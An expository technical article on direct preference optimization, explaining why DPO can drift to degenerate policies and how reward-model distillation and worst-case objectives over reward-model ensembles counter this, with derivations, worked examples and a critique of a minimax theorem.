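# Pessimistic and ensemble-based reward distillation for preference optimization

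## Preference data, reward models and why DPO runs to extremes

Preference optimization is a late stage of language model training in which developers adjust a model towards the responses that people prefer. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a method from 2023, does this with supervised learning on human comparisons, but it can push a model far beyond anything the comparisons support. Pessimistic and ensemble-based reward distillation methods modify DPO to counter this. They keep the supervised training but fit the model to a deliberately cautious estimate of how good each response is, such as the lowest estimate from a group of models.

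### Comparisons and rewards

A preference dataset contains prompts, each with two responses and a label marking the better one. For example, the prompt might be a Reddit post that needs a summary. An existing language model writes two summaries, and a person marks the better one. Below, $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the chosen response and $y_l$ the rejected one. Most datasets have only one label per pair, or a few at most, which causes much of the trouble with DPO.

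To turn labels into something a computer can optimize, researchers assume that every response has a hidden numerical quality, its reward $r(x,y)$, and that people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model:

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

If two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. If the rewards differ by 1, the higher-reward response is preferred 73% of the time, and if they differ by 2, 88%. The prediction depends only on this gap, so adding the same constant to the reward of every response to a prompt doesn't change it. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) prove in *Direct Preference Optimization* that adding the constant doesn't change which trained model is best either.

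A reward model is a neural network that estimates $r$. Developers usually take a language model, modify it to output a single number, and train it to minimize $-\log\sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))$ over the labelled pairs.

### The objective and its exact solution

In the older procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward model then guides the training of the language model itself. The model under training is called the policy, $\pi$, because it acts here as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. The reference policy, $\pi_{\rm ref}$, is the same model before preference training. For each prompt, RLHF looks for the policy that maximizes

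$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\rm ref}\big).$$

The second term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\rm ref})$ over responses sampled from the trained policy $\pi$. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as the trained policy favours responses that are unlikely under the reference policy. The coefficient $\beta$ controls how strongly this divergence is penalised.

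This problem has an exact solution. Collecting terms turns the objective into $\beta\log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$, where

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\rm ref}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

and $Z(x)$ is whatever makes the probabilities sum to one. A KL divergence is never negative and vanishes only when its two distributions coincide, so the best policy is $\pi^*$ itself. It takes the reference policy's probabilities and tilts them by reward. At $\beta = 0.1$, a reward advantage of 0.5 multiplies the odds of one response over another by $e^5$, about 148.

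Computing $Z(x)$ would require summing over every possible response, so RLHF approaches the optimal policy by sampling. The policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm, commonly proximal policy optimization (PPO), updates the policy to make higher-scoring responses more likely.

The reward model is only an estimate, so a policy optimized hard against it can exploit its errors. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect using a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. They trained smaller reward models on its labels, optimized policies against the smaller models, and scored the results with the large one. This score, which they treated as the true score, rose at first and later fell. Overoptimization is the later stage, when the training objective keeps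 improving but true quality declines. In their setting, a KL penalty acted much like early stopping. It did not measurably improve the true score at a given distance from the starting policy, though they warn that this result may depend on their hyperparameters.

### The DPO loss

DPO removes both the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. The trick is to read the closed-form solution backwards. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

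$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\rm ref}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x).$$

So every policy is the optimal policy for some reward, and up to a constant per prompt that reward is $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\rm ref})$. This is the policy's implicit reward. The awkward $Z(x)$ depends only on the prompt and cancels in the difference between two responses, leaving the implicit reward gap

$$g_\theta(x,y_1,y_2) = \beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_{\rm ref}(y_1\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_2\mid x)}{\pi_{\rm ref}(y_2\mid x)}\right],$$

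where $\theta$ stands for the policy's parameters. The bracket is a difference of log-ratios, and $\beta$ converts it into units of reward. Putting the gap into the Bradley–Terry model and maximizing the likelihood of the labels yields the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\rm DPO} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(g_\theta(x,y_w,y_l)\big)\big].$$

Each training step raises the log-probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, with a weight of $\beta\,\sigma(-g_\theta)$. The weight is large when the policy ranks the pair wrongly and shrinks as $g_\theta$ grows. In tests on models of up to 6 billion parameters, Rafailov and colleagues found DPO at least as effective as RLHF with PPO, and far simpler to run.

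### No finite optimum

The weight fades but never reaches zero. If a pair carries one label, the loss keeps falling for as long as the gap grows:

| Implicit reward gap | DPO loss on the pair | Log-ratio difference at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.693 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.127 | 20 |
| 5 | 0.0067 | 50 |
| 10 | 0.00005 | 100 |

If 100 people rated the same pair and 80 preferred $y_w$, the loss would be lowest at a gap of $\log(80/20)$, about 1.39. Any larger gap would raise the loss on the 20 dissenting labels by more than it lowered the loss on the other 80. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) proves that DPO has exactly one optimum in this idealized form, where the loss averages over the preference probabilities of a finite set of responses. With only one label, however, the observed preference rate is 100%, and no finite gap gives a Bradley–Terry probability of 100%.

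Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues gave an early warning about DPO in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*. As summarized by Calandriello, Guo and colleagues (2024) in *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation*, they argued that DPO loses an important source of regularization by dropping the learned reward model, and may then converge to a policy that always gives the same answer. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues proposed identity preference optimization (IPO) as an alternative. It penalizes the squared distance between the gap and a constant that is the same for every pair.

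In RLHF, $\beta$ sets the penalty for moving away from the reference policy, but in the DPO loss it only rescales the log-ratio gap between the preferred and rejected responses. Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024) point out in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* that $\beta$ can slow the optimizer's approach to the degenerate solution but doesn't change that solution.

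In practice, training does stop, because the gradient on a pair shrinks roughly like $\beta e^{-g}$ and the updates eventually become too small to matter. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (2026) models the stopping point as a threshold. At a fixed learning rate and a given $\beta$, the largest log-ratio difference that DPO can reach depends only on the tolerance $\tau$ at which training effectively halts. For large $\beta$, this difference is about $\log(\beta/\tau)/\beta$. The expression does not include human preferences, so how strongly the finished policy favours one response over another is partly an artifact of the optimizer.

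### Where the probability goes

An infinite gap might sound harmless if it only meant that the policy was very sure of the good response. It need not mean that. Fisch and colleagues study a case with two simplifying assumptions: no response appears in more than one pair, and the policy has a separate free parameter for every response. Their Proposition 1 states that, for any $\beta > 0$, every global minimizer of the DPO loss sends the ratio

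$$\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w)\,\pi_{\rm ref}(y_l)}{\pi_\theta(y_l)\,\pi_{\rm ref}(y_w)}$$

to infinity on every training pair. The proof is short. Disjoint pairs can move independently, and each pair's loss reaches its lower limit of zero only as the gap goes to infinity.

Under Corollary 1, if the reference policy gives every response a probability strictly between 0 and 1, a policy is optimal exactly when the rejected responses have zero probability in the limit and each chosen response has more than zero. Because any probability above zero is enough, an optimal policy can give almost no probability to the chosen responses and put nearly all of it on text that appears nowhere in the data.

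The DPO loss can be far lower for a useless policy than for a good one. Suppose the reference policy gives both responses in a pair equal probability, and $\beta = 0.1$. A policy that writes the chosen response 90% of the time and the rejected one 0.1% of the time has a loss of 0.41. A policy that almost always writes something unrelated, but writes the chosen response with probability $10^{-6}$ and the rejected one with probability $10^{-60}$, has a loss of 0.000004.

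Language models share parameters across responses instead of having a free parameter for each one, so Fisch and colleagues also analyse a bag-of-words model, which shares parameters and draws each word independently. For a single pair of equal-length responses, and starting from uniform weights, they prove that gradient descent on the DPO loss keeps lowering an upper bound on the probability of the chosen response. Probability shifts to strings that repeat the word that most distinguishes the chosen response from the rejected one. Suppose the vocabulary is "the", "cat", "dog" and "sat", and a rater has chosen "the cat sat" over "the dog sat". Training raises the weight of "cat", lowers that of "dog" by the same amount and leaves the others unchanged. When these weights reach +5 and −5, the probability of "the cat sat" has fallen from 0.016 to 0.00004, and that of "cat cat cat" has risen to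 0.96.

The data can also fail to determine the policy even when no gap goes to infinity. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu et al., 2024) gives an example with three responses and two contradictory labels, one for $y_1$ over $y_2$ and one for the reverse. If the reference policy gives $y_1$ and $y_2$ equal probability, any trained policy that also does so minimizes the loss. It could give each of them 50%, or give each 0.1% and the remaining 99.8% to $y_3$, which no rater saw.

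The same study tested for this in language models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, trained to summarize Reddit posts with DPO, IPO and a third loss of the same type at seven values of $\beta$. GPT-4 judged the summaries. Win rates rose and then fell as the policies moved away from the reference policy, as they do when RLHF optimizes a policy against a reward model. Where $\beta$ allowed a lot of movement, the policy was best after only a quarter of the training data and got worse with more training. Neither the DPO loss nor the implicit reward's accuracy at ranking pairs predicted the win rate well, so a developer who watches only the training curves would not see when the win rate starts to fall.

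DPO also commonly lowers the probability of the chosen responses. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) shows chosen and rejected responses both losing probability in a 410-million-parameter model while the gap between them widens. Some decline is normal because developers often fine-tune the reference policy on the chosen responses first. Those responses then start with unusually high probability, and almost any change to the policy lowers it. In experiments by Rafailov and colleagues, win rates rose early in the decline and fell only past a certain point. The decline alone is therefore weak evidence of harm, which depends on how far the probability falls and which responses gain it.

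DPO has also been criticized for its dependence on the reference policy. Its loss depends on how the policy's probabilities change relative to $\pi_{\rm ref}$, so it can fall while the rejected response remains more likely than the chosen one. Suppose the reference policy makes the rejected response 1,000 times as likely as the chosen one. With a true reward gap of 0.5 and $\beta = 0.1$, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of the chosen response over the rejected one by 148, which leaves the rejected response almost seven times as likely. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue from such cases that DPO and RLHF match only when the reference policy is good enough. But they acknowledge that the closed-form optimum of RLHF has the same defect here, so the example seems to count against anchoring to a bad reference policy at least as much as against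 DPO.

### Distilling a reward model

The remedy that Fisch and colleagues propose is to give every pair a finite target. They train an ordinary reward model first, and then fit the policy's implicit reward gap to the reward model's gap by least squares:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\rm distill}(r,\pi_\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y_1,y_2)}\Big[\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2) - g_\theta(x,y_1,y_2)\big)^2\Big].$$

This is the distillation loss, named after the older practice of training one network to reproduce another's outputs. The resulting method, distilled DPO (d-DPO), is still supervised learning on a fixed dataset. The reward model scores each response once, before the policy is trained, and it can be much larger than the policy because it isn't needed after training.

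Suppose the reward model scores the chosen response 1.5 above the rejected one, which predicts that it would win about 82% of comparisons. With $\beta = 0.1$, the distillation loss on this pair is zero when the log-ratio difference is 15, so the policy stops there. If it overshoots to 20, its implicit reward gap is 2.0, the loss rises to 0.25 and the gradient pulls the policy back. Plain DPO has a loss of 0.20 at a difference of 15 and keeps increasing the difference. A difference of 15 is still a big shift, since it multiplies the odds by about 3.3 million, so $\beta$ matters in distillation too. There it determines the difference at which the policy stops as well as how fast the policy gets there, whereas in plain DPO it only affects the speed.

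Theorem 1 of Fisch and colleagues shows that any policy that minimizes the distillation loss also maximizes the original objective, the KL-regularized reward, if three conditions hold. The reward must be deterministic and finite everywhere, the reference policy must give every response nonzero probability, and the training pairs must cover every possible pair of responses to every prompt. The proof substitutes the policy that maximizes the original objective, $\pi^*$, into the loss and gets zero on every pair. Any other minimizer must also reach zero on every pair, which fixes the ratio between the probabilities of any two responses. Since probabilities sum to one, that minimizer must equal $\pi^*$. The proof does not use the Bradley–Terry model, so the reward can come from any source.

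The result depends mostly on the coverage condition, which no dataset meets. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, there are about $10^{47}$ ten-word responses. On a realistic set of disjoint pairs, the loss fixes only the ratio within each pair, so a policy can match every target exactly and still keep nearly all its probability on text outside the data. Distillation removes the infinite gaps but does not by itself prevent this. Developers can reduce the problem by adding more pairs, because distillation pairs need no human label and a reward model can score as many sampled responses as developers generate. The simplest recipe in the paper, though, reuses the original preference pairs.

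The finite targets come from a reward model. If that model is trained on one label per pair, it minimizes the same $-\log\sigma$ loss as DPO, so in principle its gaps can also grow without bound. Fisch and colleagues respond that a real-valued model always gives finite gaps, that developers can regularize it as much as they like before using it to train the policy, and that earlier studies found separate reward models to generalize better than implicit ones. It is reasonable to expect such a model to give good targets, but this is an empirical question, because the theorem takes the reward as given.

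Others arrived at the same loss independently. Mao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Don't Forget Your Reward Values*, objected that DPO uses only the order of two responses and ignores the size of the gap between them. They sample several responses per prompt from the reference policy and divide each reward gap by the standard deviation of the rewards for that prompt. This puts prompts on a common scale, but it also magnifies trivial differences where all the responses are about equally good. Gao, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *REBEL*, replace PPO with the regression. They write $1/\eta$ in place of $\beta$, and after each round they collect fresh responses and make the current policy the new reference. IPO is also a special case of this loss, in which every chosen response has a reward of 1 and every rejected one a reward of 0.

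*Beyond RLHF* (2025) objects that the squared error lacks a statistical justification and that absolute error, for example, might work equally well. The choice doesn't affect Theorem 1, because any loss that is zero only at an exact match has the same minimizer under full coverage. It matters when the policy cannot match every target and has to trade errors on some pairs against errors on others.

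A more serious problem is a reward model that is wrong. If the raters' choices happened to favour long summaries, the reward model may learn to reward length rather than quality. The gaps between its rewards will be finite, but a policy trained to match them will reproduce the mistake. Fisch and colleagues acknowledge that distilling a single poor reward model can still produce a degenerate policy, so they use pessimism, which means training for the worst case over several plausible reward models.

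## The worst-case objective over a set of reward models

When several reward models trained on human comparisons score some responses differently, Fisch and colleagues judge each policy by the lowest score any of the models gives it, and look for the policy whose lowest score is highest. Averaging the scores is another option, but a single model that greatly overrates a response can still pull the average up.

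### The max-min objective

Write $\mathcal{S}=\{r_1,\dots,r_k\}$ for the reward set, the collection of reward functions that the developer treats as plausible. The objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{r\in\mathcal{S}}\;V(\pi,r),$$

$$V(\pi,r)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)]-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\rm ref}}[r(x,y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\rm ref})\Big].$$

The first two terms together are the policy's advantage, which is how much higher $r$ scores the policy's responses, on average, than those of the reference policy. The last term is the usual RLHF penalty. If $\mathcal{S}$ contains only one reward, the reference policy's score is a constant and the problem reduces to ordinary RLHF.

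The objective averages over prompts before taking the minimum, so it selects one reward model for all prompts. A model that gives the policy low scores on coding questions and high scores on poetry is compared with the others only by its overall average. Taking a separate minimum for each prompt would be more cautious. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) takes a minimum for each response, over trained policies instead of reward models.

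The reference policy scores zero under every reward, because its advantage and KL penalty are both zero. The best policy's worst-case score is therefore at least zero, so if the true reward is in $\mathcal{S}$, the best policy cannot be worse than the reference policy. Fisch and colleagues also write that the optimal policy keeps a large advantage under every reward in the set, but this holds only if a policy with such an advantage exists, and it may not.

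### Why the objective subtracts a baseline

Comparisons depend only on differences between rewards, so two reward models can make identical predictions even if one scores every response 10 points higher. Taking the minimum over reward models would therefore compare scores that have no common zero. *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) subtracts a baseline from its worst-case objective to avoid this problem.

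Suppose two responses are equally likely under the reference policy. Reward model A scores them 2 and 0, and reward model B scores them 10.5 and 10. A policy that gives the first response with probability $p$ has expected reward $2p$ under A and $10+0.5p$ under B. Without a baseline, A gives the minimum at every $p$, so the smaller gap between B's scores never affects the worst-case objective. Subtracting the reference policy's expected reward under each model removes the offset of 10 and leaves $2p-1$ for A and $0.5p-0.25$ for B. B then gives the minimum whenever $p$ is above one half.

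Another way to fix the constant is to centre the rewards. In *Robust Direct Preference Optimization for Offline Learning*, Ahmed, Wang and Wang (2026) estimate rewards that sum to zero for each prompt, then let each response's reward vary within a radius $\kappa$ of its estimate $\hat r$. Because they subtract no baseline, the worst case is $\hat r-\kappa$ for every policy, and the optimal policy is the reference policy exponentially tilted by $(\hat r-\kappa)/\beta$.

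This is convenient, but it gives a different kind of caution. Suppose the estimates are 0.5 and −0.5, both radii are 0.5, and $\beta=1$. Without a baseline, the worst-case rewards are 0 and −1. The gap is still 1, so the policy gives the first response 73% of the time, as it would with no uncertainty. With the reference baseline, the worst case for a policy that favours the first response lowers that response's reward to 0 and raises the other's to 0, so the best policy is the reference policy. The objective of Ahmed and colleagues therefore moves the policy away from responses that are more uncertain than their alternatives, while the baseline version also keeps the policy closer to the reference policy when all responses are equally uncertain.

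### From the worst case to the nearest policy

As written, the objective requires a search over policies with a search over rewards inside it. Theorem 2 of Fisch and colleagues gives a simpler rule. Each reward $r$ in the set has its own optimal policy $\pi_r$, the reference policy tilted by $r/\beta$. According to the theorem, the $\pi_r$ closest to the reference policy in forward KL divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\rm ref}\,\|\,\pi_r)$, solves the max-min problem.

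The derivation starts by swapping the maximum and the minimum:

$$\max_\pi\min_{r\in\mathcal{S}}V(\pi,r)=\min_{r\in\mathcal{S}}\max_\pi V(\pi,r).$$

In general only "$\le$" holds, because the policy on the right can adapt to a known reward and so does at least as well. Equality needs a condition on $\mathcal{S}$, which we assume for now.

After the swap, the inner problem is RLHF with a known reward, and its solution is $\pi_r$. As in DPO, $r=\beta\log(\pi_r/\pi_{\rm ref})+\beta\log Z_r$, where $Z_r$ is the normalizing constant of $\pi_r$. For one prompt, the two average scores in $V(\pi_r,r)$ become

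$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_r}[r]=\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_r\|\pi_{\rm ref})+\beta\log Z_r,$$

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\rm ref}}[r]=-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\rm ref}\|\pi_r)+\beta\log Z_r.$$

Subtract the second from the first, then subtract the penalty $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_r\|\pi_{\rm ref})$. The awkward $\beta\log Z_r$ cancels, and so does the penalty. What remains is

$$\max_\pi V(\pi,r)=\beta\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\rm ref}\,\|\,\pi_r)\big].$$

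Minimizing over $r$ now means choosing the reward whose candidate is closest to the reference policy.

One step remains, because two problems can have equal values without having the same solution. Let $\hat r$ be the reward that the minimization selects, $\hat\pi$ the solution of the original max-min problem, and $v$ their common value. Then

$$v=\min_{r\in\mathcal{S}}V(\hat\pi,r)\;\le\;V(\hat\pi,\hat r)\;\le\;\max_\pi V(\pi,\hat r)=v.$$

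All the terms in the chain must be equal, so $\hat\pi$ is a best policy for $\hat r$. The KL penalty makes that best policy unique, so $\hat\pi=\pi_{\hat r}$. Fisch and colleagues leave this step out of their proof. Liu and colleagues prove the corresponding result for their objective and also attribute it to the KL penalty.

The objective penalises $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\rm ref})$, but its solution involves the forward KL, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\rm ref}\|\pi)$, because the baseline averages the reward over the reference policy's responses. The direction makes a big difference for degenerate policies. If the reference policy is split evenly between two responses, a policy that always gives the first has a penalty of only $\log 2\approx0.69$ in the original objective, but its forward KL is infinite because it never gives the second. Such a candidate cannot be the nearest to the reference policy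 in forward KL if any other candidate is at a finite distance.

Fisch and colleagues note that any baseline policy could replace the reference policy. By the same algebra, the selected candidate is then the one that gives the baseline's responses the highest average log-probability. Liu and colleagues derive a supervised term on chosen responses in this way.

The swap also lets a developer learn the pessimistic reward first and optimize the policy second. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) takes this order too. It describes fine-tuning a reward model against a policy that exploits it, while keeping the reward model's prediction error on the preference data low, and then optimizing the final policy.

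### A case where the theorem holds

In the earlier example with two equally likely responses, setting $\beta=1$ and removing model B's offset makes the rewards (2, 0) and (0.5, 0). Both models score the first response higher, but by different amounts. The candidate for the first reward gives that response with probability $\sigma(2)=0.88$, and the candidate for the second gives it with probability $\sigma(0.5)=0.62$.

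| Policy | Probability of first response | Value under (2, 0) | Value under (0.5, 0) | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best for (2, 0) | 0.88 | 0.43 | −0.14 | −0.14 |
| Best for (0.5, 0) | 0.62 | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Reference | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the middle row, the advantage under (0.5, 0) is $0.5\times(0.622-0.5)=0.061$, and subtracting the KL penalty of 0.030 leaves 0.031. This matches the forward KL from the reference policy to this candidate, as the derivation requires. The forward KL to the bolder candidate is 0.43, so the theorem selects the cautious one.

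No other policy does better, because above one half the second reward is the lower one and 0.62 is the best response to it, while below one half both advantages are negative. The bolder policy would be the right choice if the first reward model were correct, but it would be worse for the developer than no training if the second were correct.

### Where the swap fails

Now let the two models disagree about which response is better, with rewards (1, −1) and (−1, 1). A policy that gives the first response with probability $p$ has an advantage of $2p-1$ under one model and $1-2p$ under the other. Its worst case is therefore

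$$-|2p-1|-\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\rm ref}),$$

which is negative everywhere except at $p=0.5$. The true optimum is the reference policy, with a value of 0.

Theorem 2 gives a different answer. The candidates have $p=0.88$ and $p=0.12$, and both are at a forward KL of 0.43 from the reference policy. Either one satisfies the theorem, with a value of 0.43. But under the opposing reward, the first candidate has an advantage of −0.76 and a penalty of 0.33, so its worst case is about −1.09. The other candidate has the same worst case by symmetry. The reference policy is not a candidate, because neither reward produces it.

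The error is in the swap, which Fisch and colleagues justify in their appendix by saying that the objective is linear in the reward and convex in the policy. "Convex" is a slip, since the objective is concave in the policy, as the maximization requires. The real gap is that the standard argument works only if $\mathcal{S}$ is also convex, meaning that it contains every weighted average of any two rewards in it. Fisch and colleagues define $\mathcal{S}$ as a list of $k$ reward models, which isn't convex if it contains two or more different rewards.

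Liu and colleagues state the missing condition for their version of the objective, which adds a term for how well each reward fits the data. The reward class must be compact, which ensures that a worst case exists, and the objective must be "convex-like" over the class. Convex-like means that for any two rewards and any weights, some reward in the class gives every policy a value no higher than the weighted average of the values under those two rewards. This holds for any convex class, such as the class of linear reward models. *Sail into the Headwind* (2024) makes the same assumptions and uses Fan's 1953 minimax theorem to prove a similar swap. The objective is not convex-like over the pair (1, −1) and (−1, 1), because with equal weights a policy's average value is minus its KL penalty, and each reward gives some policy a value higher than that average.

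We can fix this by replacing $\mathcal{S}$ with its convex hull, the set of all weighted averages of its members. This adds candidate rewards but leaves the original max-min problem unchanged. For a fixed policy, $V$ is linear in the reward, so an average of rewards can never give a lower value than the lowest of the rewards being averaged. In the example, the equal average of the two rewards is (0, 0), its optimal policy is the reference policy, and the forward KL is 0. The theorem now gives the right policy and value.

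The new candidates are easy to describe. If the averaged reward puts weight $w_i$ on $r_i$, its policy is

$$\pi_w(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\prod_i \pi_{r_i}(y\mid x)^{w_i},$$

a weighted geometric mean of the original candidates. A response needs reasonable probability under all the candidates with substantial weight to keep much probability here.

The optimal policy can differ from the reference even when the reward models disagree. Suppose three responses are equally likely under the reference policy, $\beta=1$, and the rewards are (2, −2, 1) and (−2, 2, 1). Each model gives its highest reward to the response that the other rates lowest, and both rate the third response fairly high. The policy optimized for either reward alone produces that reward's top response 72% of the time and has a worst-case value of −1.94. The policy optimized for the equal average of the rewards, (0, 0, 1), produces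 the third response 58% of the time and has a value of 0.12 under both models. This policy is the true optimum, but the original theorem misses it because it considers only the two policies optimized for a single reward.

For a finite set, the theorem holds exactly when the nearest candidate gets its lowest score from its own reward. In that case, no policy has a higher worst-case score, because none scores higher under that reward. The pair (2, 0) and (0.5, 0) meets this condition, since the nearest candidate scores 0.03 under its own reward and 0.21 under the other. The pair (1, −1) and (−1, 1) fails it, since either candidate scores 0.43 under its own reward and −1.09 under the other. Developers with a few reward models could estimate these scores using samples from the policy and the reference policy.

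It is hard to say how much the gap matters in practice. It does no harm where reward models agree on direction and differ only in strength, as in the first example, but it matters where they contradict each other, and protecting against such cases is a large part of why people use several models. The loss that Fisch and colleagues train with relaxes the theorem by also admitting rewards close to those in $\mathcal{S}$. These rewards form a convex set around a single reward model, so the swap is sound in that case, but around several models they form a union of separate regions, which generally isn't convex.

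### How large the set should be

Adding a reward to $\mathcal{S}$ can only lower a policy's worst case or leave it unchanged. Fisch and colleagues note that a small set may contain nothing close to the true reward, while a very rich set forces the policy to stay almost identical to the reference policy, because any change is penalised by at least one reward in the set. They recommend the smallest set that contains a reasonable approximation to the true reward.

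For example, suppose the reference policy is again evenly split between two responses and $\beta=1$. The estimated reward gap in favour of the first response is 2, but the true gap is 0.5. The developer takes the worst case over an interval of gaps centred on the estimate. This interval is convex, so the theorem applies.

| Reward gaps in the set | Probability of first response | Worst-case value | Value under the true reward |
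|---|---|---|---|
| 2 only | 0.88 | 0.434 | −0.137 |
| 1 to 3 | 0.73 | 0.120 | 0.005 |
| 0.5 to 3.5 | 0.62 | 0.031 | 0.031 |
| 0 to 4 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 to 5 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |

In the first two rows, the set excludes the true gap, so the worst-case value overstates the true value. The third set is just wide enough to include the true gap and gives the best result. Once the interval reaches zero, the reference policy is optimal and further widening has no effect.

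Caution lowers the policy's value when the estimate is nearly right. If the true gap were 1.5, the policy trained on the estimate alone would have a value of 0.243, and the one trained on the third set only 0.153. The developer doesn't know the true gap, so can't use the table to pick a width. The width has to be chosen from evidence about how wrong the reward models tend to be, or by a rule such as keeping every reward that fits the data nearly as well as the best one.

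The number of reward models in a set is a poor measure of how cautious the resulting policy will be. After the convex repair, the reference policy is optimal if and only if some weighted average of the rewards gives all responses to any given prompt the same score. Two models that are exact opposites always have such an average, but ten that agree closely may not.

A single uninformative reward model can also determine which policy is selected. If one model has barely been trained and gives nearly the same score to everything, its candidate policy is almost identical to the reference policy. That candidate will usually be the nearest to the reference policy and so, by the theorem, the one selected. The baseline removes differences in offset between reward models but not differences in scale, so a model with compressed scores has more influence than its accuracy justifies. Developers have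 to check for this when they assemble the set.

Gupta, Fisch and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mitigating Preference Hacking in Policy Optimization with Pessimism* that a KL penalty measures only how far the policy has moved, regardless of how uncertain the reward is there. Raising $\beta$ with one reward model would be a simpler way to be cautious, but it would not make the penalty depend on that uncertainty. The penalty would still have to be strong enough to prevent overoptimization and weak enough to allow useful learning.

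For example, with the earlier reward (2, 0) alone, raising $\beta$ from 1 to 4 lowers the probability of the first response from 0.88 to 0.62, the same as in the pessimistic solution. But suppose there is a second prompt on which both reward models give a reward gap of 2. The higher $\beta$ lowers the probability to 0.62 there too, while the pessimistic policy keeps it at 0.88 and lowers it only on the first prompt, where the models disagree.

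The advantage depends on a set of reward models whose disagreements reflect real uncertainty. Gupta and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the distillation paper, say a core difficulty is being pessimistic enough while still learning effectively. They judge that earlier methods using reward ensembles or pessimism, including distillation, had only modest success in standard settings.

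## How the set of reward models is built

Taking the worst case over several reward models helps only if at least one of them does not overrate a bad response. Identical training runs would produce models with the same mistakes, so developers vary something between runs. What they vary determines which mistakes the models still share, and shared mistakes don't show up as disagreement.

| Construction | What differs between members | Errors it can expose |
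|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning seeds | Starting weights of the scoring layer, order of the data | Accidents of one training run |
| Pretraining seeds | The underlying language model as well | Errors that come from one pretrained model |
| Overlapping data splits | A small share of the comparisons | Dependence on a few comparisons |
| Disjoint data splits | All of the comparisons | The same, including wrong labels |
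| Low-rank adapters | Small matrices added to a shared model | Accidents of one training run, at lower cost |
| Checkpoints of one run | Amount of training | Dependence on when training stopped |
| Subsets with different biases | How often a known feature wins | Dependence on that feature |

According to *RewardUQ* (2026), ensembles are the most common way to estimate a reward model's uncertainty. Most of the evidence about them comes from reinforcement learning and from best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses from an unchanged policy and keeps the one with the highest reward score.

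### Random seeds

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) followed the design of Gao and colleagues and used a 7-billion-parameter reward model in place of human raters. They trained five smaller reward models on the same data, changing only the random seed. In one version, they also mislabelled 25% of the pairs to imitate disagreement between raters. They then optimized a policy for the average of the five scores, the lowest score, or the average minus a penalty for disagreement among the models.

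With best-of-n sampling at 12,500 responses per prompt, the ensembles beat the average single model by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones, as scored by the large model. When the labels were noisy, averaging still led to overoptimization, but the two cautious rules did not.

Overoptimization was harder to control with PPO. Without a KL penalty, the cautious rules reduced it but did not eliminate it. Adding a small KL penalty, with a coefficient of 0.01, eliminated the rest without noticeably reducing quality, whereas a single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2 and lost a lot of quality. Ensembles of four reward models did noticeably better than ensembles of three, and adding a fifth model helped little.

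This setup favours ensembles. The large model both produced the labels and judged the results, so apart from the random mislabelling, the labels had no bias that all five members could learn.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used human-labelled data and also varied the pretraining. They pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, and fine-tuned each one five times for each task, which gave them 25 reward models per task and size.

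The 25 models had almost the same accuracy on held-out comparisons. For Reddit summaries at the largest size, accuracy averaged 71.4% with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when one model was used to select the best of n responses, models with different pretraining scored the selected responses much lower than models with the same pretraining did. Given 16 responses, two models with different pretraining gave their highest scores to different responses more than half the time.

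Each ensemble had five members. On summaries, with best-of-n sampling and averaged scores, the ensemble with different pretraining seeds beat the supervised starting model on 90% of prompts, compared with 87.3% for an ensemble that differed only in fine-tuning seeds and 85.3% for the average single model. A larger reward model trained on the same data judged these comparisons. The language model PaLM 2 also rated the pretraining ensemble higher on summaries, but its ratings showed no significant difference between the two types of ensemble on a dialogue task.

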